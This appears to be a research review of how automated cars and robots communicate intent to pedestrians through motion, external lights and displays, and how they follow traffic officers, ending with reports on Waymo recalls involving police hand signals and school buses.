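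Human data in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* support braking early and stopping well before the pedestrian. When cars approached at the same speed, people started crossing sooner if the car braked earlier and stopped farther away. Braking time and stopping distance changed together, so the comparison can't show which matters more. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* tested light signals on the outside of an automated car. With the lights on, participants decided to cross in 94% of 640 trials when the car began slowing five seconds away, compared with 85% when it began 2.5 seconds away. Some of the difference may reflect the longer gap, which would have made crossing safer whether or not the car yielded.

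*Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee, 2024) describes a headset study in which 30 people could identify a slowing vehicle's intention from its movement, and crossed more often when it was yielding to them. That is encouraging, but drivers in slow queues like the one in Leeds have many more reasons to slow down.

A vehicle can also keep moving to show that it intends to go first. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle. Pedestrians gave way in 43% of contested encounters and went first in the rest. But the 540 crossings included three emergency stops, which is far too many for a public street.

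Shifting sideways causes the least delay, but its meaning is less obvious. In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter showed 1,104 people animated clips of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The thesis behind the study, *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent*, lists shifts of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres. Moving towards the pedestrian to yield and away to continue worked better than the opposite, perhaps because a car that yields this way looks as if it is pulling over. Relying on this signal would be risky because someone could equally take a move away as an offer of more room, and a car that moves towards a person leaves less space if anything goes wrong.

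### A car with a hidden driver

In 2015, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues studied how people respond to a car when its movement is their only cue (*Ghost Driver*, 2016). They disguised the driver as a car seat, with see-through fabric over the face, and added fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to the car. The driver kept both hands low on the steering wheel. Of 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

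The team filmed 67 encounters on the Stanford campus. Of these, 49 were at a car park exit, where pedestrians had right of way, and 18 were at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved off again just as the person was about to cross.

Most people crossed normally. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. When the car restarted, some people slowed down or stopped and looked again for a driver. One said they had waited to see what the car would do, begun to cross, and stopped when it seemed to start.

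Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with special signals. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people can often manage without seeing a driver when the car moves much as they expect. In the study, a person still controlled the brakes, the pedestrians had priority, and many were excited to see a driverless car. One person annoyed by the car's creeping said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver. People who meet such cars every day may be less forgiving.

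### Changing the speed profile

*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, by Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, tested 15 speed profiles for cars. Twenty-two people tried to cross a virtual street once with each profile, which gave 328 usable attempts. In two profiles, the car used the firm early braking described above, slowing from 20 to 3 km/h in three seconds and then rolling slowly from five or eight metres away. Others deliberately broke the usual conventions. In one, a stopped car lurched forward whenever the person looked at it. In another, a slow car sped up if the person was in its lane and looking elsewhere.

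Participants were most likely to think the car was reacting to them when it yielded or behaved strangely, and much less likely when it kept a constant speed. Strange behavior also surprised them most. Among three cars that would all arrive in eight seconds at 15 km/h, the one that accelerated to that speed surprised twice as many people as the other two, although several said they were surprised by its very slow start.

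This shows that people think a car's changes of speed are directed at them. It is weaker evidence that they understand the intended message, because Schmidt and colleagues asked participants whether the car had reacted and whether it was surprising, not what it would do next. Participants found it hard to believe that a car would threaten them on purpose, and some blamed negligence. One concluded that the car must have been stopping for something else originally.

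People crossed in front of the car in 82% of 263 attempts, excluding those with movement profiles meant to prevent crossing. They had come expecting to cross and usually had plenty of time, so a high crossing rate doesn't prove that a car's movement is clear.

### What warehouse workers want

Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* draws on a focus group, a shift doing the workers' job and three studies of cart-moving robots at Amazon. In one study, 16 workers walked around a robot and said what they noticed. Apart from its lights, which the researchers were asking about, they commented on its motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on anything else. The samples were small and only one researcher coded the comments, but motion came up in every study with workers.

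Workers mostly asked for predictable movement, such as straight paths, little jerking and no sudden reversing. None of them suggested legible motion. When they acted out how a robot should pass someone, they used an imaginary indicator or a wave to show which side it would pass on.

Legible motion can still be useful there. The workers also wanted robots to keep to one side of an aisle, so that everyone could tell where to pass. Keeping to one side has the same effect as the early shift in the pavement example, but the robot does it all the time. The workers wanted to know each robot's destination too, and one suggested displaying it on the robot's back. Predictable motion is most useful to people who know the robot's goal, or who see the same robot often enough to learn how it usually moves. Someone who meets a delivery robot for the first time doesn't know either of these things.

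Fraune and Knepper have not yet tested these requests on robots, but their observations suggest how early a robot should show which side it will pass on. Workers with carts settled on a side when they were about 3 metres apart in cluttered areas and up to 15 metres apart in open ones.

### Hesitating to give way

When two people reach for the same object, one of them often pauses or pulls back a little. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded such movements and reproduced them on a robot arm. A survey of 86 people showed that observers could recognise the robot's hesitation.

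In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) extracted an acceleration pattern from human movements and applied it to a robot sharing a task with a person. People saw the robot as hesitating, but the gesture didn't significantly help or hinder the team compared with abruptly avoiding a collision.

Later versions reacted to the person during the conflict, so the two could negotiate who went first. In *Negotiating with robots*, written five years after the first thesis, Moon reported that conflicts were resolved faster and the shared task went significantly better, without endangering the person. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also found benefits over a robot that simply stopped. The comparisons differ, but a likely explanation is that a hesitation helps when the person's response changes what the robot does next.

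A mobile robot can show that it is giving way by backing up. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler asked 50 people in virtual reality to set how far and how fast a robot should reverse to signal this at a doorway. The robots resembled Starship's delivery robots but ranged from 17 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. Participants made larger robots reverse farther. For a robot 70 centimetres long, formulas fitted to the results give about 65 centimetres, whether people see it from the front or the side. The median movement took one second.

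These are useful starting values, but Reinhardt and Bengler had demonstrated the movement and explained its meaning beforehand, so the study can't show whether a stranger would understand it. Reversing also conflicts with what the warehouse workers wanted, and in a crowd the robot could back into someone. Stopping early and to one side would often be safer.

### When people misread a movement

People differ in how they expect a robot to move. For one of the robots in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, observers did not expect the reach designed to be predictable any more than the one designed to be legible. When five new people were asked how the robot would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would push against the neighbouring object.

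People can also draw the wrong conclusion about a robot's abilities. One warehouse worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. Another observer might have thought the same stop was a fault. On a street, a movement that is clear to the person it is meant for may mislead somebody else. If the delivery robot shifts right to show one person where it will pass, someone standing on that side sees it coming straight at them. Planners should calculate how legible a movement is to everyone nearby who may have to respond.

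A movement also becomes less informative if the matching action often doesn't follow. Suppose 90% of cars that are going to yield brake early, compared with 5% of cars that aren't. Early braking then raises a 50% chance of yielding to 95%. If cars start slowing down just to see what people do, and 30% of those that don't yield now brake early, the same braking raises the chance to only 75%.

The previous section recommends slowing early, but a person may take this as a promise to give way. A car that has slowed should speed up again only once the person has waved it on, stepped back or stayed put for a couple of seconds. The hidden-driver and virtual-reality studies show that broken promises cause hesitation and sometimes mistrust. They don't show how long the mistrust lasts, because people had too few encounters with each kind of behaviour.

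Designers can also use the mathematics of legibility to mislead people. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion could increase trust and comfort during joint work, but also extended the method to deception. A car could use it to look as if it won't stop when it will. That might work once to keep someone from stepping out, but it would make the car's next honest signal less believable.

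### Testing legibility

The simplest test is to show people a video and ask them to stop it as soon as they know what the vehicle will do. Testers record the answer and the time. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the average score hid people's confusion about very exaggerated paths, because people tended to answer either at once or near the end.

Cutting the clip at fixed moments avoids this. For a car approaching at 30 km/h, testers could cut it when the car is 30, 25 or 19 metres from the pedestrian. The last cut is at 19 metres because anyone who steps out later has to trust the car to brake. Each viewer then chooses between "it will let me go", "it will go first", "it is responding to something else" and "I can't tell", and says how sure they are. Without the last two answers, viewers would have to choose between yielding and going, and testers wouldn't learn that the movement looked strange.

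The clips should run at normal speed, from the height and position of a pedestrian. Dragan and Srinivasa slowed theirs down, which gave viewers time they wouldn't have on a street. Half the cars should go before the pedestrian, and some should slow for a queue or a junction. Otherwise a viewer who always answers "it will let me go" gets a perfect score. Testers should count wrong "it will let me go" answers separately, because that mistake could lead someone to step in front of a moving car.

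Testers should show each person only one version of the movement, because people who have seen one version know better what to look for in another. If 65% of people correctly identify a car's intention at 19 metres and a new braking profile raises that to 80%, testers need about 140 people per version for a good chance of detecting the improvement. Testers should also include clips of human drivers for comparison.

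People can know what a car will do and still be unwilling to walk in front of it. The best profiles should therefore go on to a test track, where observers can time how soon people start crossing after the car begins to brake and count how often they stop halfway.

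## Showing intent through lights, displays and sound

A car's movement can't show that it will give way until it starts to slow, and even then people may not know whom it is slowing for. Lights, text, symbols and sounds on the outside of the vehicle could show its intent sooner. Researchers call these external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs. By mid-2019 there were already 70 designs, including strips of light, googly eyes and a smile (de Winter and Dodou, 2022, *External human–machine interfaces*).

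### Four kinds of message

| Message | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car's state | A coloured light while the car drives itself | People know that nobody inside is in control | It doesn't show whether the car will stop |
| The car's next move | A strip that pulses when the car is giving way | People learn the plan before the car brakes | They may stop checking whether it really brakes |
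| Acknowledgement | "I SEE YOU" | It replaces the driver's look | A car can detect someone and still go first |
| Advice | "WALK" | People understand it without training | The car can vouch only for itself |

A light that shows whether the car is driving itself is useful when someone in the driver's seat is looking at a phone. Pedestrians can tell that this person isn't driving, and de Winter and Dodou add that a police officer would know not to issue a fine.

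Displaying a car's next move gives people information they can't get from its movement. De Winter and Dodou describe a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which 28 people held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The car began braking 35 metres away. People felt safe earlier with any of the four displays than with none, and the difference was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car had started braking.

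Telling pedestrians what to do is the most disputed choice because its safety depends on what everyone else in the street is doing. Human-factors experts and the international document on these displays, ISO 23049:2018, recommend against it, since a conventional car may be approaching in the next lane or the wrong person may act on the message. The Highway Code discourages drivers from waving people across a zebra crossing for much the same reason.

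Defenders of displays that tell pedestrians what to do can point out that pedestrian traffic lights also give instructions, and that people understand "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly but have to learn what a pulsing strip means. They argue that advice is safe if the car can establish that the way is clear. To do that, the car would have to observe every lane the person will cross, and a van can hide a cyclist from the car's sensors as well as from the pedestrian.

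People have misread even simple messages, including "GO", arrows and a red lamp, because they couldn't tell whether the display showed what the car would do or what they should do. Designers often choose cyan because it has no set meaning in traffic, but some shades look green.

### One light for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most experiments have involved one pedestrian and one car. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people each act as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver in virtual reality. In half of the 18 scenes, the automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed when it was giving way. Nobody told participants what the light meant.

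| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |

People felt better with the light whether they were driving, cycling or walking, but its effect on their behaviour was mixed. Drivers entered the junction sooner, cyclists entered later, and the light had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road.

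The drivers faced a deadlock in which German priority rules required each of three vehicles to wait for another. A light would plausibly help there, since neither the rules nor the stationary cars showed who would go. The cyclists already had priority over the turning cars. In two of their three kinds of scene, they looked at the cars more when the light was present, which may have slowed them down.

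Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. That fits how participants felt, but the cyclists' delay needs an explanation before such lights become common in cities. The automated car gave way in every scene, so the light never misled anyone. The participants were all between 21 and 30, and most were students.

### Displaying a message only when intentions clash

A display that comes on for every pedestrian will often come on when nobody needs it. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display designed to appear only when the car's and the pedestrian's plans seem to conflict.

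The system starts by calculating the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the crossing point at the same moment as the car:

*a* = 2 × (*d* − *v* × *T*) ÷ *T*²

Here *d* is the pedestrian's distance from that point, *v* is their speed, and *T* is the time the car will take to reach it. If the pedestrian is three metres away and walking at 1.4 m/s, and the car will arrive in three seconds, *a* is 2 × (3 − 4.2) ÷ 9, or −0.27 m/s². The pedestrian would have to slow down to meet the car, so they are on course to cross first. The system does the same calculation with the roles reversed.

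Sun and colleagues used 275 encounters from drone recordings to find the boundary between going first and giving way. The system then gives each side a score, *s*, which is close to 1 if that side seems set to go first and close to 0 if it seems set to wait. It combines the two scores:

agreement = *s*(car) × (1 − *s*(pedestrian)) + *s*(pedestrian) × (1 − *s*(car))

If the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, agreement is 0.905, above the cut-off of 0.9, so the display stays blank. If both are 0.05, each side is waiting for the other and agreement is only 0.095, so a yielding car displays "WALK". If both seem set to go and the car won't yield, it displays "DON'T WALK".

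Thirty-two people tried this in virtual reality. When the car yielded, they started crossing 6.9 seconds after first looking at it if it had no display, 5.4 seconds if its display came on at a fixed distance of 25 metres, and 4.8 seconds if it had the new display. The 0.6-second difference between the two displays is small compared with the variation between people, which was around two seconds.

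The effect on attention may matter more. Participants rated their attention to the surroundings at 7.3 out of 10 without a display, 6.3 with the fixed-distance display and 7.0 with the new one. They needed that attention because a human-driven car was approaching in the other lane at 25 km/h, even when the automated car displayed "WALK". Critics of displays that advise pedestrians worry about this situation.

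The new display was also only partly selective, coming on in every trial when the car yielded and in 17 of 32 trials when it didn't.

### Whether people follow the display or the brakes

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, compared braking and light signals using a real automated car at a zebra crossing on a Spanish university campus. A backup driver sat behind the sun visor but did not intervene. The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 40 metres or harder from 20 metres. In half of these runs, a light strip on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake.

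After each run, the 32 participants rated their confidence that the car would stop for them. This is how many chose one of the top two answers out of seven:

| Braking | Strip off | Strip on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle, from 40 m | 15 | 26 |
| Harder, from 20 m | 10 | 17 |

The strip raised people's confidence with both gentle and harder braking. With gentle braking, people also stepped into the lane while the car was farther away, but with harder braking the strip made no significant difference to when they stepped out. People were about as confident in a car that braked harder with the strip on as in one that braked gently with it off, yet they waited until the harder-braking car was closer before stepping out.

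Izquierdo and colleagues infer that the car's movement influenced people more than its display did. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. The strip turned green when braking began, so when the car braked harder, people saw a red light for an extra 20 metres and had good reason to wait. A cleaner test would change the light at the same distance for both braking levels.

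### A car that responds to a gesture

Pedestrians can also start the exchange. *I See Your Gesture* (Epke, Kooijman and de Winter, 2021) had 26 people in motion-tracking suits stand at a virtual crossing while cars approached at 50 km/h. In some blocks of trials, they could raise a hand to ask the car to stop. The car responded only if they raised a hand while it was between 50 and 30 metres away, and only in half of the trials. In some blocks, a yielding car also displayed "I SEE YOU".

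Participants raised a hand in about 70% of the trials where they could, though the researchers had told them about the gesture beforehand.

With the display, people lowered their hand 0.8 seconds sooner, presumably because they knew the car had responded. They also found a yielding car easier to predict, rating the difficulty at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 when the car replied to their gesture, compared with 4.1 when it didn't. Participants ranked the gesture with a reply first among the four arrangements and the display alone second. A gesture without a reply did hardly better than no communication.

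When the car didn't stop, being able to gesture made the car's behaviour harder to predict (5.7, versus 4.8 without gestures). Epke and colleagues expect the same confusion on streets where only some makes of car recognise a raised hand. About half the time, people raised their hand before the car was close enough to respond, so a real system would need to detect gestures from more than 50 metres away or risk missing them.

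The system also registered a raised hand in about 3% of trials in blocks without gestures. Because gestures are rare on real streets, nearly a third of its detections there would be false.

The car displayed "I SEE YOU" only when it was stopping, so participants could take the message to mean that it would yield. If a car also displayed the message to people it had detected but would not stop for, someone could read it the same way and step into the road.

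### When people rely on the display too much

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested how people respond when a display they have learned to trust is wrong. Sixty people made up to 50 crossings each in a room-sized simulator with a projected street. The researchers told them that a pulsing white band on the car meant it was giving way. The band came on a second before the car began to slow for one group and a second after for the other.

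The band was accurate 18 times. On the 37th trial, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and arrived 2.8 seconds later. By then, 35% of participants had walked onto the road, and the car hit some of them. Most of those who stayed off the road seem to have relied on the car's movement.

That figure excludes seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. With 53 people left, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 48%, and even 22% would be alarming.

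The band failed again on the 50th trial. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road when the car passed, but some people in the late-light group were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. If so, one failure made people more careful, but on a real street that failure could have killed them.

Trust also recovers quickly. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes a virtual-reality study of 18 people in which one group saw wrong displays, such as a green walking figure on a car that kept going. That group's trust fell sharply, then recovered as soon as the display worked again. In the simulator, ratings of trust recovered quickly too, but people stepped out later than they had before the failure.

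Even rare errors would add up. If the fleet of 3,000 cars imagined earlier gave one false signal in every 10,000 encounters, it would give 15 a day. About five people a day would step out if they reacted as participants did in the simulator.

A light connected directly to the brakes would prevent some of these errors, because it couldn't come on while the car kept its speed. But it also couldn't give the early warning that made displays so useful in De Clercq's experiment. That trade-off seems fair, because strangers need to be able to trust the car.

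### One message, several readers

A display can be accurate and still mislead someone. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h turns on its yielding light and brakes gently to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, as in the campus study. A second pedestrian, standing at the kerb 20 metres ahead of the car, sees the same light and steps out. The car reaches them 2.8 seconds later, still moving at 21 km/h.

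Kaleefathullah and colleagues say the false signal they studied could realistically occur on a street when someone mistakes a display meant for another person as meant for them. They suggest teaching people about this possibility, but that wouldn't reach visitors or small children.

Aiming the light at one person is difficult because, from a car 20 metres away, two people standing a metre apart are only about three degrees apart. A message sent to one pedestrian's augmented-reality glasses would clearly be meant for that person, but it would leave out everyone without such glasses. A simpler rule is to keep the yielding light off until the car can stop before reaching anyone who might act on it. In this example, the car would wait until it had passed the second pedestrian or slowed enough to stop for both.

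Several cars can also signal to one person. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examined displays that work together across vehicles. Participants' comments suggest that linking the displays can reduce misreadings. But participants disagreed about one combination that included red. Half took it as an extra warning, and the other half found it contradictory.

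### Displays generated by language models

Human designers usually work out each message in advance. In *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked whether large language models could do this instead. They chose eight messages, including "I am about to start moving" and a delivery robot's request for help, and four devices: robotic eyes, a robotic arm, a bar of 15 lights and a screen with facial expressions.

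A model received the message, a description of the scene and instructions for controlling the device. It returned a sequence of positions and speeds, such as where each eye should point and how fast it should move there. Software then turned the sequence into a video. Four models and two human experts produced 320 sequences. Forty people rated the videos, with ten rating each one, and the best models came close to the human experts. Models that reason before answering did better than the others.

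However, raters knew the intended message and judged how well the movement expressed it. A pedestrian isn't told the message, and a waving robotic arm may seem to mean "please help me" only after someone has explained it. The videos also lasted about ten seconds, which is too long for a message from an approaching car.

Generated displays therefore seem better suited to a stuck delivery robot than to a car approaching a crossing. Even for the robot, developers should probably generate a few designs, test them and keep the best. If every vehicle generated its own signals on the spot, people could not learn what the signals meant.

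### Gimmick or necessity

De Winter and Dodou wrote their review partly because colleagues had told them that external displays might be a gimmick. The sceptics argue that pedestrians already decide when to cross by judging how vehicles move, and often can't see the driver. They also point to the lack of agreement on designs and the risks of distraction, confusion and overreliance.

In a field trial in one busy city, pedestrians often didn't notice a light strip. Kaleefathullah and colleagues made their light band brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests, so it was probably more conspicuous than many real displays would be.

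But movement can also be unclear. In a European study of 56 junction crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, 36 of these people had seen the vehicle but misjudged what would happen. Some wrongly believed that the driver had seen them. An acknowledgement light might have warned them by staying off, but only if they had learned to expect it to come on.

Many people also want displays. When 30 people met an automated shuttle that signalled its intention, 17 called the signals necessary, eight called them helpful but unnecessary, and five saw no need for them. At an airport, 102 vehicles carried a front brake light for three and a half months, and staff reported good experiences with it more often than bad ones. But the campus experiment suggests that people may like a display that makes no difference to their safety.

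A display can help when vehicles are slow or stopped and their movement reveals little. De Winter and Dodou describe an online study in which drivers' eye contact had no effect when the car was far away but made people more willing to cross when it was slowing or waiting. Colley and colleagues' deadlocked junction, where the light saved drivers about a second, fits the same pattern. A display is a poor remedy for late braking, and if people need one to understand an ordinary stop, the car should probably brake differently.

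### What vehicles carry, and what the rules require

Vehicles in service use simpler signals than many laboratory designs. Waymo's robotaxis have a small roof display that shows passengers' initials so they can find their car. By early 2024, Waymo was also using the display to signal that a car was yielding to a pedestrian and to show a pedestrian symbol to drivers behind. ISO 23049 describes a similar use, in which a car approaching a crossing alerts the driver behind to people that driver can't see.

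Delivery robots use lights, flags and sounds, such as the horn and recorded voice used in Seoul, mostly to get noticed. None of these signals shows which side a robot will pass on.

ISO 23049 calls for signals that people will notice but that won't distract them. It doesn't explain how to achieve this and recommends almost nothing about how the signals should look. As late as April 2026, Colley and colleagues presented a common design as a step towards standardization.

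In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lights that show only whether its cars are driving themselves. The approvals don't settle how a car should signal that it will yield.

Rules on sound are more specific. UN Regulation 138 requires quiet electric cars to make a sound at speeds up to 20 km/h, with a pitch that changes with speed, so people can hear them slow down. It doesn't require a sound once the car has stopped, so a blind pedestrian may not know that a car is waiting. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech. But everyone nearby hears a spoken "you can cross", so, like a light, it doesn't make clear who may cross.

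### Testing a display, including when it fails

Testers should first try a display on people who know nothing about it. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood a display and predicted the car's behaviour more easily after someone had explained the display's logic. Results from a briefed group are therefore a poor guide to how a tourist would respond on a first encounter. A second group should get the explanation, to show how much practice and teaching could help.

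Kaß, Schoch and colleagues published a standardized test procedure in 2020, reprinted in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*. With any procedure, testers should compare how pedestrians respond with and without the display when the car brakes identically. They should also include cars that don't yield, conventional cars in the next lane and a second pedestrian. Testers should record when pedestrians step out and whether they check the other lane, because people can report more confidence without crossing any sooner.

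Once participants have seen the display work many times, it should fail in several ways:

| Failure | What happens | Response to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False promise | The light comes on but the car keeps its speed | Stepping out |
| Message for someone else | The light comes on but the car stops 20 metres further on | Stepping out |
| Missing message | The car stops but the light stays off | Waiting for more than three seconds |
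| Broken promise | The light goes off and the car starts moving while the person is crossing | Carrying on without looking |

People become more careful after experiencing a failure, so each participant can supply only one first reaction. Testers therefore need many participants rather than repeated trials with a few. If 35% of people step out with the current display and designers hope to cut that to 15%, testers need about 70 people for each version. These trials belong in a simulator, where someone who trusts a false light can step in front of a car without getting hurt.

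## Following people who direct traffic

When a pedestrian waves a car on, the car can weigh the wave against everything else it has observed, but it must obey a police officer directing traffic. Drivers have to stop for an officer's raised palm even if the light is green, and go when the officer beckons even if it is red. Road workers, school crossing guards and firefighters also direct traffic, but their legal powers vary by place.

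### Authority, command and addressee

The car first has to recognise that someone has the authority to direct traffic. High-visibility jackets are weak evidence, because cyclists and couriers wear them too. Stronger evidence is that the person is standing in the road and facing the traffic. The best evidence may be that other drivers are already doing what the person signals.

An officer's command should be easier to read than a pedestrian's wave, because officers make their gestures large so that every driver can see them. But it can be harder to tell who the command is for, since an officer may hold one stream of traffic while beckoning another. If the streams come from different roads, the direction of the officer's body and arms will usually show which one is meant. But from 20 metres away, two lanes 3.5 metres apart differ by only about 10 degrees, which is close to the error of the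 gaze estimates described earlier. If the officer holds a turning lane and releases the lane beside it, the car may have to work out which lane was released by watching which nearby vehicles move.

An officer's "stop" applies until the officer lifts it, whereas a pedestrian's wave is over in a second or two. The car therefore has to stay stopped until it recognises that the officer has lifted the signal.

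### A car that stopped and then moved off

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning people directing traffic at junctions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall came after a collision. A robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

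The Chinese news outlet 界面 reported NHTSA's description of the defect in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). A car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped, and could enter the junction without permission. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September. Waymo finished updating them on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. If the September release contained the fix, it took seven weeks to reach every car.

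This is a narrower failure than not understanding police officers, because the car had recognised and obeyed the signal. Two years earlier, Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* that an independent evaluation had found the company's cars could respond correctly to traffic officers' hand signals. The evaluation is compatible with the recall, because a test that ends once the car has stopped will pass software that drops the command a few seconds later.

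### Remembering a command

Suppose that officers at a junction lift a "stop" after 20 seconds on average, and are equally likely to lift it at any moment. That is a rate of about 5% per second. If a lorry then hides the officer for *t* seconds, the probability that the "stop" still applies is:

P(still in force) = exp(−0.05 × *t*)

| Seconds without a view of the officer | Probability that the "stop" is still in force |
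| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.05 |
| 92 | 0.01 |

A system without memory in effect has zero in every row. Once the officer disappears from the camera images, the system follows the traffic light again, and if the light is green, the car drives off.

If going at the wrong moment is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, as assumed earlier, the car should move only when the probability falls below about 1%, which takes 92 seconds. It will rarely have to wait that long, because it can look for other evidence.

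If the vehicle hiding the officer is crossing from the side road, the officer is probably still holding traffic on the car's own road. Suppose a lorry is ten times as likely to cross while the "stop" is in force as after the officer has lifted it. Four seconds after the car loses sight of the officer, the crossing lorry raises the probability that the "stop" is still in force from 0.82 to 0.98. If the cars in the next lane set off instead, and they are ten times as likely to do so once the officer has lifted the "stop", the probability falls to 0.31, which is still far too high for the car to go.

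A robotaxi can also obey a remembered "stop" signal for too long. An officer may walk back to the patrol car without ever waving traffic on, and a robotaxi that keeps waiting for that wave will block the road. A workable rule is for the car to stay stopped until the officer or a colleague beckons it on, or until the officer has visibly left and other drivers are following the lights again. If the car has had no view of the officer for 20 seconds and neither has happened, it can ask a remote adviser.

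A "go" signal should expire much sooner. If the car loses sight of the officer before it reaches the stop line, it should wait at the line. If it is already in the junction, it should clear the junction.

### Passing stopped school buses

School bus drivers also command other drivers to stop, using the bus's red lights and stop arm. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when the lights are flashing and the arm is out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns the lights off and pulls the arm in.

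NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on. Their software had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

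Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

NHTSA had opened an inquiry after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district alone then listed 19 incidents. Waymo's update did not end the problem. Palyekar reports for Reuters that federal accident investigators are looking into Waymo cars that passed a stopped school bus in Texas in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another query, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the update had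 failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo had reported installing the update, according to Claims Journal.

The cars in the 2025 recall had responded to the bus, but another goal overrode the "stop", so a better detector of flashing lights would not have helped. Developers can guard against this by ranking a "stop" from someone in authority above aims such as making progress or clearing the way, so that only a release or an immediate danger can override it.

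### Police cars, cones and signs

Officers can also direct traffic with their cars instead of gestures. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the "traffic break", which the California Highway Patrol uses to clear debris or a crash. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass.

In November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi moved back into the stopped lane. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, adds that it had put on its turn signal. Potter dates the encounter to 6 November and Maxwell to 10 November. The later date fits better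 with Rivers (2026), whose *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* places the encounter a day after three robotaxis drove into a construction zone.

The robotaxi failed to read people here, although it had only their driving to go on. Hogan was also confused by a first traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that a police officer who is swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. The robotaxi could not have drawn that inference from a list of hand signals.

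Police1, a news site for police officers, describes a similar case in Los Angeles, where a robotaxi drove through a junction blocked by patrol cars with lights and sirens on. It passed officers who were holding a suspect at gunpoint, and the officers then ordered it to leave.

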